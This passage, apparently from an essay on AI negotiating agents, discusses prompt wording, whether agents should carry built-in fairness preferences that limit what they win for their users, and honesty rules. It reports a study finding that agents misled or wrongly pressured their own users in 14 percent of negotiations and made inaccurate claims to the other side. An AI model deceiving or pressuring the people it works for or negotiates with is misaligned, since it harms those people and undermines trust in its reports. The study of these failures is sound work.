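Other evidence suggests that a prompt's wording can matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition between agents with human-written prompts. Warmth was crucial to an agent's success, while dominance helped it claim more of the value when it reached a deal. An agent can be warm without giving money away, so this isn't evidence for a high β. Imas and colleagues, whose work Liang and Xu summarize, gave different people the same model and found that differences between the people carried over into the deals and even grew.

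One argument for built-in preferences is that they would protect the person on the other side of the deal. If every agent only does what its user wants, people with weak agents will lose money to people with strong ones, and Project Deal suggests that many won't notice. Delegation may also make selfishness easier, because people can blame the machine for a mean offer. An agent that disliked being far ahead would limit both problems. If all agents were like this, users would lose nothing on average, since two guilty agents in the bicycle example earn their users the same $50 average as two human-pattern agents.

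The weakness of this argument is that it holds only if everyone's agent holds back. A user with the only guilty agent in the market loses $18 a deal in the example and has a good reason to switch to a competitor's. Developers would face a social dilemma of their own, because each would gain customers by making its agent a little less considerate than the rest.

Requiring agents to be honest would avoid much of this conflict. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14 percent of negotiations, with rates from 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Inaccurate claims and similar misconduct toward the other side rose from 2.6 to 5.5 percent when a user was present. Neither kind of misconduct was measurably related to the payout, so developers could train agents out of both without costing users money, and users could still decide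 how hard to bargain.

An honest counterpart doesn't help someone whose own agent bargains badly. For the worst of those cases, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that blocks any contract on which the user would lose money. The check requires only the user's costs and expected revenue, not a judgment about what is fair.
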